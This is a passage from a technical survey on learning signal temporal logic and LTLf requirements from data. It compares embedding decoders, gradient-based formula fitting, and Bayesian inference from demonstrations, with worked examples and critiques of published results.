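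When there are few variables, a decoder can also work from the complete truth table, which fully specifies the formula's meaning. In *Boolformer*, d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer to produce a formula from such a table. For a function that compares two five-bit numbers, it found a formula with 17 operators, while the standard method of listing rows would need several thousand.

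Their model usually fails when a function needs more than about 100 operators, and most functions do. Ten variables have 2<sup>1024</sup> possible truth tables. The model can write at most 200 symbols, chosen from ten variables and three operators, so it can write fewer than 2<sup>741</sup> expressions. Almost no truth table has a formula this short, however good the decoder is. Useful requirements are much simpler than random functions, so the limit matters less in practice, but some functions that are simple to describe also exceed it. The model could write an exact formula for "an odd number of these variables are true" only up to four variables.

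### Looking up the nearest formula

A different approach is to prepare a large collection of formulas in advance and return the one whose vector is closest to the request. *Deep Sketched Output Kernel Regression for Structured Prediction* (2024) describes the general method and recommends it where the possible answers are roughly known, as in identifying molecules. Saveri and Bortolussi (2024) applied it to STL with a database of about 10 million formulas, which they built as follows:

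1. List every template with up to five nodes and three variables. The program starts from single comparisons such as x ≥ c, then adds temporal operators and negations and joins smaller templates with "and", "or" and "until".
2. Fill in the numbers from a grid, with ten evenly spaced thresholds from −4 to 4 and ten evenly spaced time bounds from 0 to 100.
3. Compute each formula's robustness on a fixed set of traces, and drop the formula if its values are too similar to those of one already kept.
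4. Compute the kernel embedding of each remaining formula against 1,000 anchors.
5. Store the embeddings in six indexes, split by number of variables (one, two or three) and by maximum size (four or five nodes).

The split by size lets a program search the smaller formulas first. Within an index, the software groups similar vectors into cells and, for each vector being looked up, searches only the cells near it. It also stores a compressed code for each vector, which cuts storage from about 70 gigabytes to 180 megabytes. As a result, it may occasionally miss the closest formula. Building the database took about 20 hours but only has to be done once. Looking up 1,000 vectors takes about a second.

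The grid suits the kernel's default traces, so a user has to rescale real data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a room's temperature has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 3, and the recordings last 70 minutes. The requirement "reach 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stay above 22 for an hour" has five nodes, so its template is in the database. But after conversion back to degrees, the available thresholds near 22 and 25 are 21.3, 24 and 26.7, and the time bounds are almost 8 minutes apart. The closest settings on the grid would give something like "reach 24 degrees within 8 minutes and then stay above 21.3 for 62 minutes". A program could then refit the formula's four numbers to the data.

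Saveri and Bortolussi tested the database with 1,000 random target formulas for each of four size ranges. The table shows the kernel similarity between the target and the top result, where 1 is the maximum:

| Nodes in the target | Median similarity | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Small targets don't score close to 1 either, probably because their thresholds and time bounds rarely fall on the grid. But quality drops only slightly for targets four times larger than anything in the database, evidently because many large random formulas behave much like some small formula on typical traces.

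### A Transformer that writes the formula

Candussio and colleagues (2025) replaced the database with a 12-layer Transformer that writes the formula from left to right. Its vocabulary has 35 tokens for numbers, operators, brackets and spaces, plus a few control tokens such as an end marker. At each step, the network predicts the next token from the kernel embedding and the tokens written so far, until it produces the end marker.

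Training data are easy to produce, because a program can generate a random formula and compute its embedding, which then serves as the input, with the formula as the target output. Candussio and colleagues made four training sets of 78,000 formulas each. Three contained formulas with syntax trees 2 to 7 levels deep, with the depths in different proportions. The fourth was a random mixture with depths from 2 to 23, and the models trained on it did best.

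This decoder has no built-in grammar rules, unlike the graph autoencoder's, and has to learn them from examples. The best model produced only valid formulas after about one and a half passes through its training data. After ten passes, more than 85% of the formulas from every model were valid.

Candussio and colleagues compared the Transformer with the database on 3,000 test formulas of depths 2 to 7. They measured the share of traces on which the original and the decoded formula gave opposite verdicts:

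| Decoder | Median | Upper quartile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 9.1% | 18.0% | 48.3% |
| Transformer, 1,024-number vectors, 10 passes | 4.2% | 13.5% | 75.7% |
| Transformer, 1,024-number vectors, 20 passes | 2.7% | 10.9% | 66.3% |
| Transformer, 512-number vectors, 20 passes | 3.6% | 11.6% | 55.6% |

The Transformer is clearly better in a typical case, but its rare failures are worse. In the worst 1% of cases, the best model's formula contradicts the original on at least 66% of traces. About three quarters of randomly chosen formulas would do better. In the database's worst 1% of cases, the formula contradicts the original on at least 48% of traces, which is about average for a random formula.

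Three smaller tests gave mixed results:

- On 400 formulas for which the database did especially badly, every Transformer beat it. This comparison favours the Transformers, because Candussio and colleagues chose the formulas for the database's failures.
- On 500 formulas of depth 8, the database did best. The Transformers trained on the random mixture, which included a few formulas this deep, came close. The others, which had never seen that depth, did slightly worse.
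- On 15 requirements from real engineering applications, a Transformer trained on the random mixture did best and the database came second. Fifteen formulas are too few to settle much.

The database's success at depth 8 is surprising, because a formula that deep has at least eight nodes and the database contains only formulas with up to five. The Transformer can generate longer formulas, but this apparently helps less than expected when the target is deeper than most of its training examples.

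The Transformer also tends to produce formulas that are simpler than the originals. Candussio and colleagues attribute this to the random training set, in which formulas with similar vectors can look very different and short formulas are the most common. The shorter versions may not be easier for people to understand.

If a vector doesn't correspond to any formula, the Transformer is likely to output an ungrammatical string, which at least lets the user see the problem. The database always returns a valid formula, even if the nearest one is far away, so the user has to check the distance. The database is also much faster, since the Transformer takes half a second to a second per vector.

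Candussio and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of decoder on vectors from the neural network that imitates the kernel. They trained it for only five passes over the training data, to test how easily a decoder can extract a formula from these vectors. They then computed the cosine similarity between the robustness values of the original and decoded formulas on the same traces. The median was 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the database and 0.985 for the best 2025 Transformer, both working from kernel embeddings. The inversion is therefore approximate and, so far, less accurate than a database lookup from kernel vectors, although Candussio and colleagues describe their embeddings as invertible on this evidence. Longer training might narrow the gap.

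### Checking the decoded formula

Every decoder makes errors, so a vector that a search program predicts will separate normal from faulty traces well may decode to a formula that does not. Saveri and Bortolussi (2024) and Candussio and colleagues (2025) therefore decode each candidate vector and compute the separation score G from the decoded formula's robustness on the labelled traces. If the Transformer outputs an invalid formula, the search program gives that vector an extremely low score and moves on to other regions.

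Even a small decoding error can matter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 traces show a dangerous failure, and the vector represents a requirement that rejects exactly those 100. If the vector is decoded to the formula "true", the result accepts all 100 failures but disagrees with the intended requirement on only 1% of traces, which is below the Transformer's median of 2.7%.

A quick check is to embed the decoded formula and compare the result with the original vector. This should catch large errors, such as a formula that contradicts the target on most traces. It can easily miss the formula "true" in the example, because the kernel gives little weight to rare traces. To find that error, someone has to run the formula on labelled traces that include the failures.

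Scoring can also improve the result when a decoder produces several candidate formulas. d'Ascoli and colleagues sample ten formulas from their model for each truth table and rank them by how well they fit the table. An STL decoder could rank its candidates by how well they fit labelled traces, and discard any formula that accepts a known failure.

Candussio and colleagues (2025) think useful theoretical guarantees for a neural decoder are extremely hard to derive. Without such a guarantee, evidence about a vector does not carry over to the formula decoded from it. To prove that a system meets the requirement, an engineer has to give the verifier the written formula, and the proof covers that formula even if it differs from what the vector described.

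## Using gradients to search for a requirement

Researchers use gradients to search for requirements in two ways. The first is to move through the space of formula vectors, decode promising vectors and score the resulting formulas on the data. The second is the only one that differentiates the formula itself. It calculates how the formula's robustness changes with each threshold and time bound, then adjusts these numbers to improve the fit.

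### Searching the space of formula vectors

The retrieval program by Saveri and Bortolussi looks for the formula with the highest separation score G, as the genetic program ROGE does. It begins with just ten formulas whose vectors and scores it has computed. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the pairs of vector and score. This statistical model estimates the score at any other vector, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the vectors already scored.
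2. Find a vector v with a high value of μ(v) + √β σ(v), where μ is the estimated score, σ is its uncertainty and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. The program climbs this "acquisition function" by gradient steps.
3. Look up the stored formula whose vector is closest to v.
4. Compute that formula's robustness on all the labelled traces, and from this its actual score G.
5. Add the new pair to the data and return to step 1.

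The search ends when the best score stops improving or the program reaches its iteration limit. It returns the best-scoring formula it has found.

Suppose β = 1 and the model estimates a score of 2 ± 0.1 at one vector and 1.5 ± 0.8 at another. The acquisition values are 2.1 and 2.3, so the program tries the second vector, although its estimated score is lower. If the formula at that vector scores poorly, the uncertainty in that region shrinks and the search moves elsewhere.

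The gradient in step 2 is that of the Gaussian process, which approximates the real score. The program treats the formula as a black box, putting traces in and getting a score out. The real score's gradient would be little help, because it is zero almost everywhere. All vectors in the same neighbourhood have the same nearest formula in the database, so the real score is constant within each neighbourhood and jumps at the border.

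ROGE also uses this kind of search, called Bayesian optimization, but only to fit the few numbers in a template, whereas here a single search chooses both the structure and the numbers.

Ten starting points seem very few for a space with 1,000 dimensions. Two likely reasons the search works anyway are that most of the variation between formulas lies in a few directions, as the stl2vec experiments showed, and that the test problems have very short solutions. Saveri and Bortolussi don't report how well scoring formulas drawn at random from the database would work, so it is hard to say how much the Gaussian process contributes.

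### Results on five benchmarks

Saveri and Bortolussi tested the program on five small datasets of traces, using five-fold cross-validation.

| Task | Traces in each class | Readings per trace | Misclassification rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear system | 100 and 100 | 100 | 0% | 7 s |
| Ship tracks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 61 | 7% | 12 s |
| Human activity: resting or moving | 36 and 58 | 50 | 0% | 8 s |
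| Robot arm: normal or collision | 44 and 26 | 15 | 1% | 12 s |
| Train cruise control | 100 and 100 | 100 | 3% | 8 s |

The best formulas all have three nodes or fewer. For the linear system, the program found F≥70 (x ≤ 1.16), which means "at some point from step 70 on, x is at most 1.16". For human activity, it found G(x ≥ −0.75), where x is a rescaled measure of how much a person's acceleration varies. The robot data contain forces along three axes, but the formula uses only one of them.

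For the ships, the retrieval program found (x₂ ≥ 23.19) U (x₁ ≤ 32.56). This is almost the same requirement that ROGE found, with both thresholds within one unit, but ROGE's formula also has a time interval. The retrieval program was faster, taking 12 seconds to ROGE's 73, but it was less accurate, as ROGE made no errors on this task.

The published figures for the ships are also inconsistent. Saveri and Bortolussi report a recall of 1, meaning the formula accepted all the good traces, and a precision of 0.97, meaning 97% of the traces it accepted were good. With equally many good and bad traces, these figures imply an error rate of about 1.5%, not the published 7%.

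Recall was 1 on all five tasks, which means the formulas accepted every good trace. Saveri and Bortolussi mistakenly conclude from this that their formulas never produce false positives, which here are bad traces that a formula accepts. A formula that accepted every trace would also have a recall of 1. False positives lower precision, which was below 1 for the ships, the robot arm and the train. So the formulas raised no false alarms, but they missed some anomalies, which is usually the worse error for a safety monitor.

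The times compare well with the 22 to 73 seconds that earlier papers report for the same datasets. However, Saveri and Bortolussi used a high-end graphics processor and took the other times from those papers. Saveri and Bortolussi's own times also leave out the time to build the database.

Candussio and colleagues ran the same kind of search with their Transformer as the decoder, starting from 100 formulas instead of ten. They used the same datasets except the ship tracks. A search took about 120 seconds with vectors of 512 numbers and about 300 seconds with 1,024, partly because many vectors decoded to invalid formulas.

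The results also varied much more. The best formula on each dataset made no errors, but one version of the model misclassified 17% of the robot traces on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between runs. On human activity, another version had a mean error of 13.7% and a standard deviation of 27.4 points. Four perfect runs and a fifth with about 68% errors would produce those human activity figures, so the average probably reflects an occasional complete failure. It is therefore safer to run the method several times and keep the formula that does best on traces set aside for comparing them.

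### Why min and max give poor gradients

The alternative is to differentiate the formula's robustness. Take the template "eventually x is at least c" and four traces from the introduction to mining: two positive ones with maxima of 5 and 4, and two negative ones with maximum 3. The robustness on each trace is its maximum minus c. Suppose the targets are a robustness of at least 0.5 on the positive traces and at most −0.5 on the negative ones, and a program minimizes the sum of the shortfalls. At c = 4.5, the only shortfall comes from the positive trace with maximum 4, whose robustness is −0.5. The derivative of this robustness with respect to c is −1, so lowering c raises it by the same amount. The program lowers c until it reaches 3.5, where all four traces meet their targets.

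This works well for a single threshold, but less well when a formula contains many minima and maxima, because each returns only one of its inputs. On the trace 1, 3, 2, 5, the robustness of "eventually x is at least 4" depends only on the last reading. A small change to any other reading has no effect, so the derivative with respect to that reading is zero. In a nested formula, each minimum or maximum selects one value from those below it, so a single reading and a single threshold determine the result for a given trace. The derivatives with respect to the other thresholds are zero, so the program can't use that trace to adjust them. When two readings are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch the whole gradient from one to the other.

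The usual remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, describe two common ones. The first is "logsumexp":

(1/τ) × ln(e<sup>τx₁</sup> + e<sup>τx₂</sup> + … + e<sup>τxₙ</sup>).

The other, "softmax", is a weighted average of the values, in which the weight of xᵢ is proportional to e<sup>τxᵢ</sup>. Both approximations approach the true maximum as the temperature parameter τ grows. For each, the smooth minimum is minus the smooth maximum of the negated values.

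For "eventually x is at least 4" on the same trace, logsumexp with τ = 1 gives a robustness of 1.19 instead of 1, and spreads the gradient over all the readings:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (x − 4) | −3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Share of the gradient, exact maximum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the gradient, logsumexp | 2% | 11% | 4% | 83% |

### What smoothing can break

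Smoothing can break the soundness of robustness, so that its sign no longer matches the true verdict. Suppose x stays at 3.9 for four steps, so that it never reaches 4. The exact robustness of "eventually x is at least 4" is −0.1, but logsumexp gives −0.1 + (ln 4)/τ:

| τ | Smoothed robustness | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | satisfied |
| 10 | 0.04 | satisfied |
| 20 | −0.03 | violated |

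Only the last verdict is correct. The overstatement can reach (ln n)/τ for n values, so a longer trace needs a higher τ to keep the same bound.

Softmax has the opposite problem. It takes an average, which can't exceed the largest value or fall below the smallest, so it can underestimate robustness for "eventually" and overestimate it for "always". For example, if the margins of "always x is at least 4" are −0.1, 1, 1 and 1, the trace violates the formula, but softmax with τ = 1 gives a robustness of about 0.45.

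Kapoor and colleagues describe a common practice of starting with strong smoothing and reducing it during training by raising τ. This gives useful gradients early on and fairly accurate values at the end. Computing the exact robustness of the finished formula also removes the smoothing error from the final verdicts, but that error may already have led the search to the wrong formula.

### Computing the gradients quickly

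STLCG, the predecessor of STLCG++, turns any STL formula into a computation graph, a chain of simple operations that standard machine-learning software can differentiate automatically. It processes a signal one step at a time from end to beginning, which is slow for long signals.

STLCG++ handles all the time steps at once. For a formula such as "eventually, between 1 and 3 steps from now, x is positive", it copies the signal into a table with one column for each starting time. It then masks every entry outside the relevant interval, so the column for step 0 keeps only the readings at steps 1, 2 and 3. The maximum of each column is the robustness at that column's starting time. This method suits graphics processors, but the table grows with at least the square of the signal's length.

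Time bounds need extra treatment because a reading is either inside an interval or outside it, so a small change to a bound usually doesn't change the robustness. Kapoor and colleagues make the boundary gradual, so that readings near the edge count partially. The robustness then varies smoothly with the time bounds, and gradient descent can fit them along with the thresholds. A network called TLINet had already learned time bounds by gradient descent in 2024, although Kapoor and colleagues believed they were the first to do this for STL.

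### Networks that encode a formula

When a template fixes a formula's structure, only the numbers in it have to be learned. To learn the structure as well, a program must make discrete choices, such as "and" or "or" and "always" or "eventually", which have no gradient. Fronda and Abbas (2022), in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, built a recurrent neural network that learns structure and numbers in one optimization, without templates. They also observed that quite different formulas can have similar misclassification rates.

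Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *TLINet*, designed a network whose parameters translate into exactly one STL formula after training. It has three kinds of modules:

- A predicate module learns a comparison, which can combine several variables, as in 2x − y > 3.
- A temporal module learns a time interval and chooses between "always" and "eventually".
- A Boolean module chooses between "and" and "or", and decides which of the formulas below it to include.

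The formula κ × max(κr₁, κr₂, …, κrₙ) covers both options in each choice of operator, where r₁ to rₙ are the robustness values and κ is either 1 or −1. With κ = 1 it gives the maximum, which corresponds to "eventually" or "or", and with κ = −1 it gives the minimum, which corresponds to "always" or "and". For the values 2, −1 and 3, κ = 1 gives 3 and κ = −1 gives −max(−2, 1, −3) = −1.

The network learns a probability p for each choice and sets κ to 1 if p is at least 0.5 and to −1 otherwise. Changing p from 0.3 to 0.4 has no effect on κ, so the true derivative is zero. Li and colleagues use a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator. The network computes robustness with κ at exactly 1 or −1, but computes gradients as if κ changed smoothly with p. This lets training continue, but the resulting gradient is a heuristic and may not lead to a better formula.

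To avoid false verdicts, Li and colleagues develop two approximations of the maximum, one for temporal operators and one for Boolean operators, and give soundness guarantees for both. They criticise several earlier networks for using unsound approximations and note that one sound alternative, based on arithmetic and geometric means, is too slow for large datasets.

TLINet is only partly template-free, because the user chooses the number of layers, the kind of module in each layer and the number of modules, and these choices limit the formulas it can learn. It also has no "until" operator, so it could not return the short formula that ROGE and the retrieval program found for the ships.

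Other researchers use TLINet as a component. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) applies it to communication systems, and *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies it when the traces in use differ statistically from the training traces. Both add conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to calibrate how far a prediction can be trusted.

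### Machine-checked derivatives

Programmers usually write the code for smooth robustness by hand and can make mistakes. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) instead defines smooth robustness in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generates the code automatically from the definitions. It covers all of STL, including "until" and nested temporal operators.

It also accepts signals with irregular gaps between readings, which STLCG and STLCG++ do not. To evaluate "eventually, between 5 and 10 seconds from now", it moves through the readings and subtracts the elapsed time from the interval. If the second reading comes 2.3 seconds after the first, the remaining interval is 2.7 to 7.7 seconds. A reading counts when the remaining interval contains zero.

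Chevallier and colleagues proved two theorems about GradSTL:

- As the smoothing goes to zero, a positive limit means that the formula is true and a negative limit means that it is false.
- When there is smoothing, the program's derivative is the correct derivative of the smoothed function.

The proof rules out errors in the derivative, but the soundness theorem does not cover the smoothed values that a program uses during training. GradSTL smooths with a version of logsumexp, so it can give the wrong sign, just as in the example where x stays at 3.9.

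GradSTL's values also differ from ordinary robustness values because the calculation compares margins with amounts of time. Suppose a signal violates "always x is at least 0" by 20, one second after the start. At that reading, GradSTL takes the larger of −20 and −1, the latter from the elapsed second, so it records a violation of about 1. The sign is right, but the size is a poor measure of how badly the signal failed.

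GradSTL also doesn't learn formulas. Chevallier and colleagues used it to adjust a simulated robot's path until the path satisfied a formula they had written themselves. It computes derivatives with respect to the signal, and learning a formula this way would also require derivatives with respect to the formula's thresholds and time bounds.

### Fuzzy truth values for LTLf

LTLf has no thresholds and its predicates are simply true or false, so there is no margin to differentiate. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, use fuzzy logic, in which a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. They compare three definitions of "and" and "or" for truth values a and b:

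| Semantics | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |

"Always" then applies "and" across all the remaining time steps, and "eventually" applies "or".

In their experiments, the formula is known and a neural network has to learn what the predicates mean. The network sees sequences of images, showing either handwritten digits or items of clothing, and learns only whether each whole sequence satisfies the formula. From this it must work out how to classify the individual images. The table shows the percentage of images it classified correctly, averaged over four settings:

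| Semantics | 2 classes | 4 classes | 6 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 99.9 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| Gödel | 99.9 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 19.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 37.6 |

The formulas also grew longer as the number of classes increased. With eight classes, Gödel semantics did little better than the 12.5% accuracy of random guessing.

Andreoni and colleagues attribute these results to the gradients. Gödel semantics uses min and max, so only one image in each sequence receives a learning signal. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, "always" over n steps has a non-zero gradient only if the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n. For five steps, the average must exceed 0.8, and 1 in 120 of the possible combinations of truth values meets this condition. Under Product semantics, nearly every step receives some gradient.

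Under product semantics, however, a series of fairly confident observations can count as a violation. If p has a truth value of 0.9 at each of ten steps, "always p" has a value of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, which is below the 0.5 that Andreoni and colleagues require for a formula to count as satisfied. Gödel semantics would give 0.9.

Some formulas that are equivalent in ordinary LTLf also stop being equivalent when truth values can fall between 0 and 1. For example, "a weak until b" ordinarily means the same as "a until b, or always a". On a two-step trace where a is 0.5 and then 0.4, and b is 0.6 and then 0.7, Product semantics gives the first formula the value 0.764 and the second 0.792. Gödel semantics preserves this equivalence. When every truth value is exactly 0 or 1, all three semantics agree with ordinary LTLf.

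The main advantage of evaluating the formula directly is speed. Earlier methods first convert it into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that can be far larger than the formula. For sequences of 200 steps and eight classes, direct evaluation with Product semantics took 1.6 seconds per pass through the training data for the logical part of the calculation, while two automaton-based methods took 24 and 33 seconds. Image accuracy was 95.6% with direct evaluation, compared with 92.2% and 95.0% for the other two methods.

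Andreoni and colleagues leave learning the formula itself to future work. The LTLf network by Wan et al. learns formulas, but from traces whose predicates already have definite truth values.

### Classifying signals and explaining the result

STELLE, the classifier by Ferfoglia and colleagues, fixes its formulas before training and uses gradient descent to train a neural network. For each signal and formula, STELLE multiplies their kernel score by a measure of how unusual the signal's robustness is, in standard deviations, compared with signals from other classes. The network predicts the signal's class from these products.

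To explain a prediction, STELLE uses integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a network's output. STELLE keeps the formulas that account for most of the decision, adjusts their thresholds to fit the data, simplifies them and joins them with "and". One explanation for a recording of hand gestures was F<sub>30–40</sub> (x₁ ≥ 2.156), which means that x₁ reaches at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40. To describe a whole class, STELLE joins several explanations with "or".

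STELLE is less accurate than Ferfoglia and colleagues suggest when they call it "competitive". It averaged 64% over ten datasets, while the strongest of the other classifiers averaged 79%. STELLE was close to the other classifiers on some tasks, such as recognising epileptic seizures from movement (94%, against an average of 97%), and far behind on other tasks.

The explanations also differ from the classifier's decisions. On a dataset of basic movements, the network classified 96% of the recordings correctly, but the class formulas recognised only half of the recordings that belonged to their class. For the epilepsy data, the class formulas had about 102 nodes on average even after simplification, which is too long for most people to follow. Explanations of single predictions were much shorter, at about 4 to 9 nodes for correctly classified recordings in the three datasets. An engineer who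 used one of these formulas as a requirement would have to test it separately, because the network's accuracy is a poor guide to the formula's.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Search among formula vectors | Gradients through the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Anything the decoder can produce, including "until" | A template, or whatever fits the network's layout |
| Thresholds and time bounds | Taken from a grid, or written digit by digit by a Transformer | Adjusted continuously |
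| Main cost | Decoding each candidate and scoring it on all traces | Training on the traces, with gradients at every step |
| Guarantees | The score is exact for the formula returned, but a better formula may exist | Soundness depends on the smoothing, and training may stop at a poor solution |

Neither route can prove that no smaller formula fits, as the exact SAT method for LTL can.

It would make sense to combine the two routes. A search among vectors could find the structure, including operators such as "until" that TLINet lacks, and gradient descent could then fit the numbers more finely than the database's grid allows. For the ships, this might narrow the gap in accuracy between the retrieval program and ROGE.

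The two methods also handle rare failures differently. Two formulas that disagree only on a few dangerous traces have almost the same vector under the default kernel, so the Gaussian process predicts almost the same score for both, even though one is safer. Gradients through the formula are computed directly from the labelled traces, so a user can give each recorded failure extra weight without changing the embedding.

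## Learning requirements from demonstrations and from a teacher's answers

A method can give failures extra weight only if the data includes them, and people who teach a robot by demonstration usually supply only successes. Chou, Ozay and Berenson note in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that asking for failures can be unsafe.

When all the demonstrations are successful, the formula "true" fits all the data, and so does "visit A or B" when the task was to visit both. The learner therefore needs a basis for preferring stricter formulas, and several methods provide one by making an assumption about how the demonstrator chose what to show.

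### Bayesian inference and the size principle

Bayesian methods give each candidate formula φ a probability based on the demonstrations D:

P(φ | D) = P(φ) × P(D | φ) ÷ (the sum of this product over all candidates).

The prior P(φ) is the probability of the formula φ before anyone sees the demonstrations D. The likelihood P(D | φ) is the probability that someone following φ would produce D. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes the size principle, which says that the more restrictive of two formulas has the higher likelihood when the demonstrations fit both.

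Suppose a robot watches people put a plate, a bowl and a fork on a table. Formula A allows any order, so it accepts six sequences. Formula B also requires the plate to come before the bowl, so it accepts three. If demonstrators choose at random among the acceptable sequences, each particular sequence has probability 1/6 under A and 1/3 under B. Every demonstration with the plate before the bowl therefore doubles the odds in favour of B. With a prior of 90% for A and 10% for B, the probabilities develop as follows:

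| Demonstrations, all with the plate before the bowl | Likelihood of B ÷ likelihood of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 8 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99% |

A single demonstration with the bowl first would rule out B. Since people make mistakes, practical methods give such a demonstration a small probability under B instead of zero.

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to LTL formulas built from three kinds of clause: a condition must always hold, a subtask must eventually be complete, or one subtask must come before another. The user supplies the atomic predicates and the list of subtasks, and the program infers which clauses belong in the formula.

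Shah and colleagues count clauses because counting the traces that each formula accepts would be difficult. They double the likelihood for each additional clause. In the example, B has one more clause than A, so this gives the correct factor of 2. In other cases the method is only approximate. A formula that fixes the order of all three objects has three ordering clauses, which gives a factor of 8, but it accepts one sequence out of six, so the correct factor is 6. They chose the penalty for violations so that one violating demonstration cancels the support of four satisfying ones.

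They first tested the method on a simulated agent that had to visit certain points and avoid threats. With five points, three of them in a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. In a task with four points, they also tried a likelihood with no bonus for strictness, and the program favoured simple, uninformative formulas. The calculation took about 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50.

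In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) inferred requirements from 71 demonstrations in which six participants set a table with up to eight pieces. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true requirement was to keep the wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece that the meal called for, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The inferred and true formulas were more than 90% similar, measured as the number of clauses they shared divided by the number appearing in either.

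The result depended on the prior over possible orderings. With one prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With another, which favoured longer sequences, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to come before the spoon. Four of the demonstrations broke this rule, so the formula rejected some of the acceptable behaviour the program had learned from.

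Shah and colleagues regard such extra ordering rules as too strict but not a cause of incorrect behaviour. This is true for a robot, which still sets the table correctly if it always places the fork first. But a monitor using the same formula would raise a false alarm whenever someone started with the spoon. The size principle relies on people varying whatever the requirement leaves open, so a habit that the demonstrators share can be learned as a requirement.

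### Assuming that demonstrators avoid unnecessary effort

Chou and colleagues assume that demonstrators try to keep some quantity low, such as the length of their path. If the task were only "visit A or B", a sensible demonstrator would go to the nearer one and stop. If a demonstrator visits both, that is evidence that the task requires both.

Their program turns this idea into a search:

1. Propose the smallest formula that fits the demonstrations and rejects every trace in a list of negative traces, which is empty at first.
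2. Look for a path that satisfies the formula at a clearly lower cost than a demonstration.
3. If there is one, add it to the negative traces and return to step 1. Otherwise, return the formula.

The program thus creates its own negative traces, so nobody has to demonstrate a failure. "Clearly lower" means below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ, where δ is the fraction by which the demonstrator may exceed the lowest possible cost.

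Suppose a demonstrator walks 12 metres, visiting A and then B, and δ is 0.2. The limit is then 12 ÷ 1.2 = 10 metres.

| Candidate formula | Shortest path that satisfies it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A or B | 7 m | rejected |
| Visit A and B in any order | 9 m | rejected |
| Visit A, then B | 11 m | kept |

A poor choice of δ changes the answer. With δ = 0.5, the limit falls to 8 metres and the program returns "visit A and B in any order". With δ = 0, the limit is 12 metres and the program rejects even the correct formula, because the demonstrator could have travelled a metre less. Chou and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator repeat the task several times and estimating the optimum from the spread of the results.

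The evidence in a demonstration also depends on the layout. If A lies on the way to B, the shortest path visits A first under either of the last two formulas, so the demonstration contains no evidence about the required order. The program needs a second demonstration from a starting point where visiting B first would be shorter.

Unlike the program by Shah and colleagues, this one can also learn the atomic predicates, such as the boundaries of the region called A. If an efficient path detours to a point and then turns away, that point is probably on the edge of a region the demonstrator had to reach. The program finds these edges with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, standard equations that hold when no small change to a path can make it more efficient without breaking a constraint. Chou and colleagues warn that careless demonstrations can make the learned boundaries inaccurate, though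 they generally affect the logical structure less.

They prove that the program returns a shortest formula that makes the demonstrations optimal, if such a formula exists. The proof assumes that step 2 always finds a better path when there is one. For robots with complicated dynamics, they use a faster search that can miss some paths. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, a simulated quadrotor, and a real arm that carried out a tabletop task.

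### Comparing demonstrations with random behaviour

Another way to measure a formula's strictness is by how rarely random behaviour would satisfy it. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses this measure in a method based on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume nothing about the demonstrator beyond what is known. Here, what is known is the probability s that the demonstrator satisfies the formula. If random actions satisfy it with probability r, each satisfying demonstration is s ÷ r times as likely as under random behaviour.

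Suppose a robot moving at random reaches its charger 50% of the time, and reaches it without crossing water 5% of the time. If every demonstration reaches the charger without crossing water, each one multiplies the likelihood by 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for "reach the charger" and by 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 for "reach the charger without crossing water". The factor is 1 for "true", the requirement that every path satisfies.

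This measure accounts for the environment. In a building without water, the rule about water excludes nothing, so both formulas get the same factor. Counting clauses would still double the likelihood for the longer formula. However, the program needs a model of the environment to calculate r.

When an environment involves chance, a demonstration can succeed through luck. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) therefore uses a causal version of the maximum entropy principle, in which each action may depend on past events but not on future chance events. It stores the model as a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a logical function. In a few toy examples, the diagram was often much smaller than a full list of everything that could happen.

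They leave open how to choose the prior and how to change a formula systematically to make it more likely. The second question matters because the set of candidate formulas is huge. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) addresses this difficulty.

### Demonstrations with recording errors

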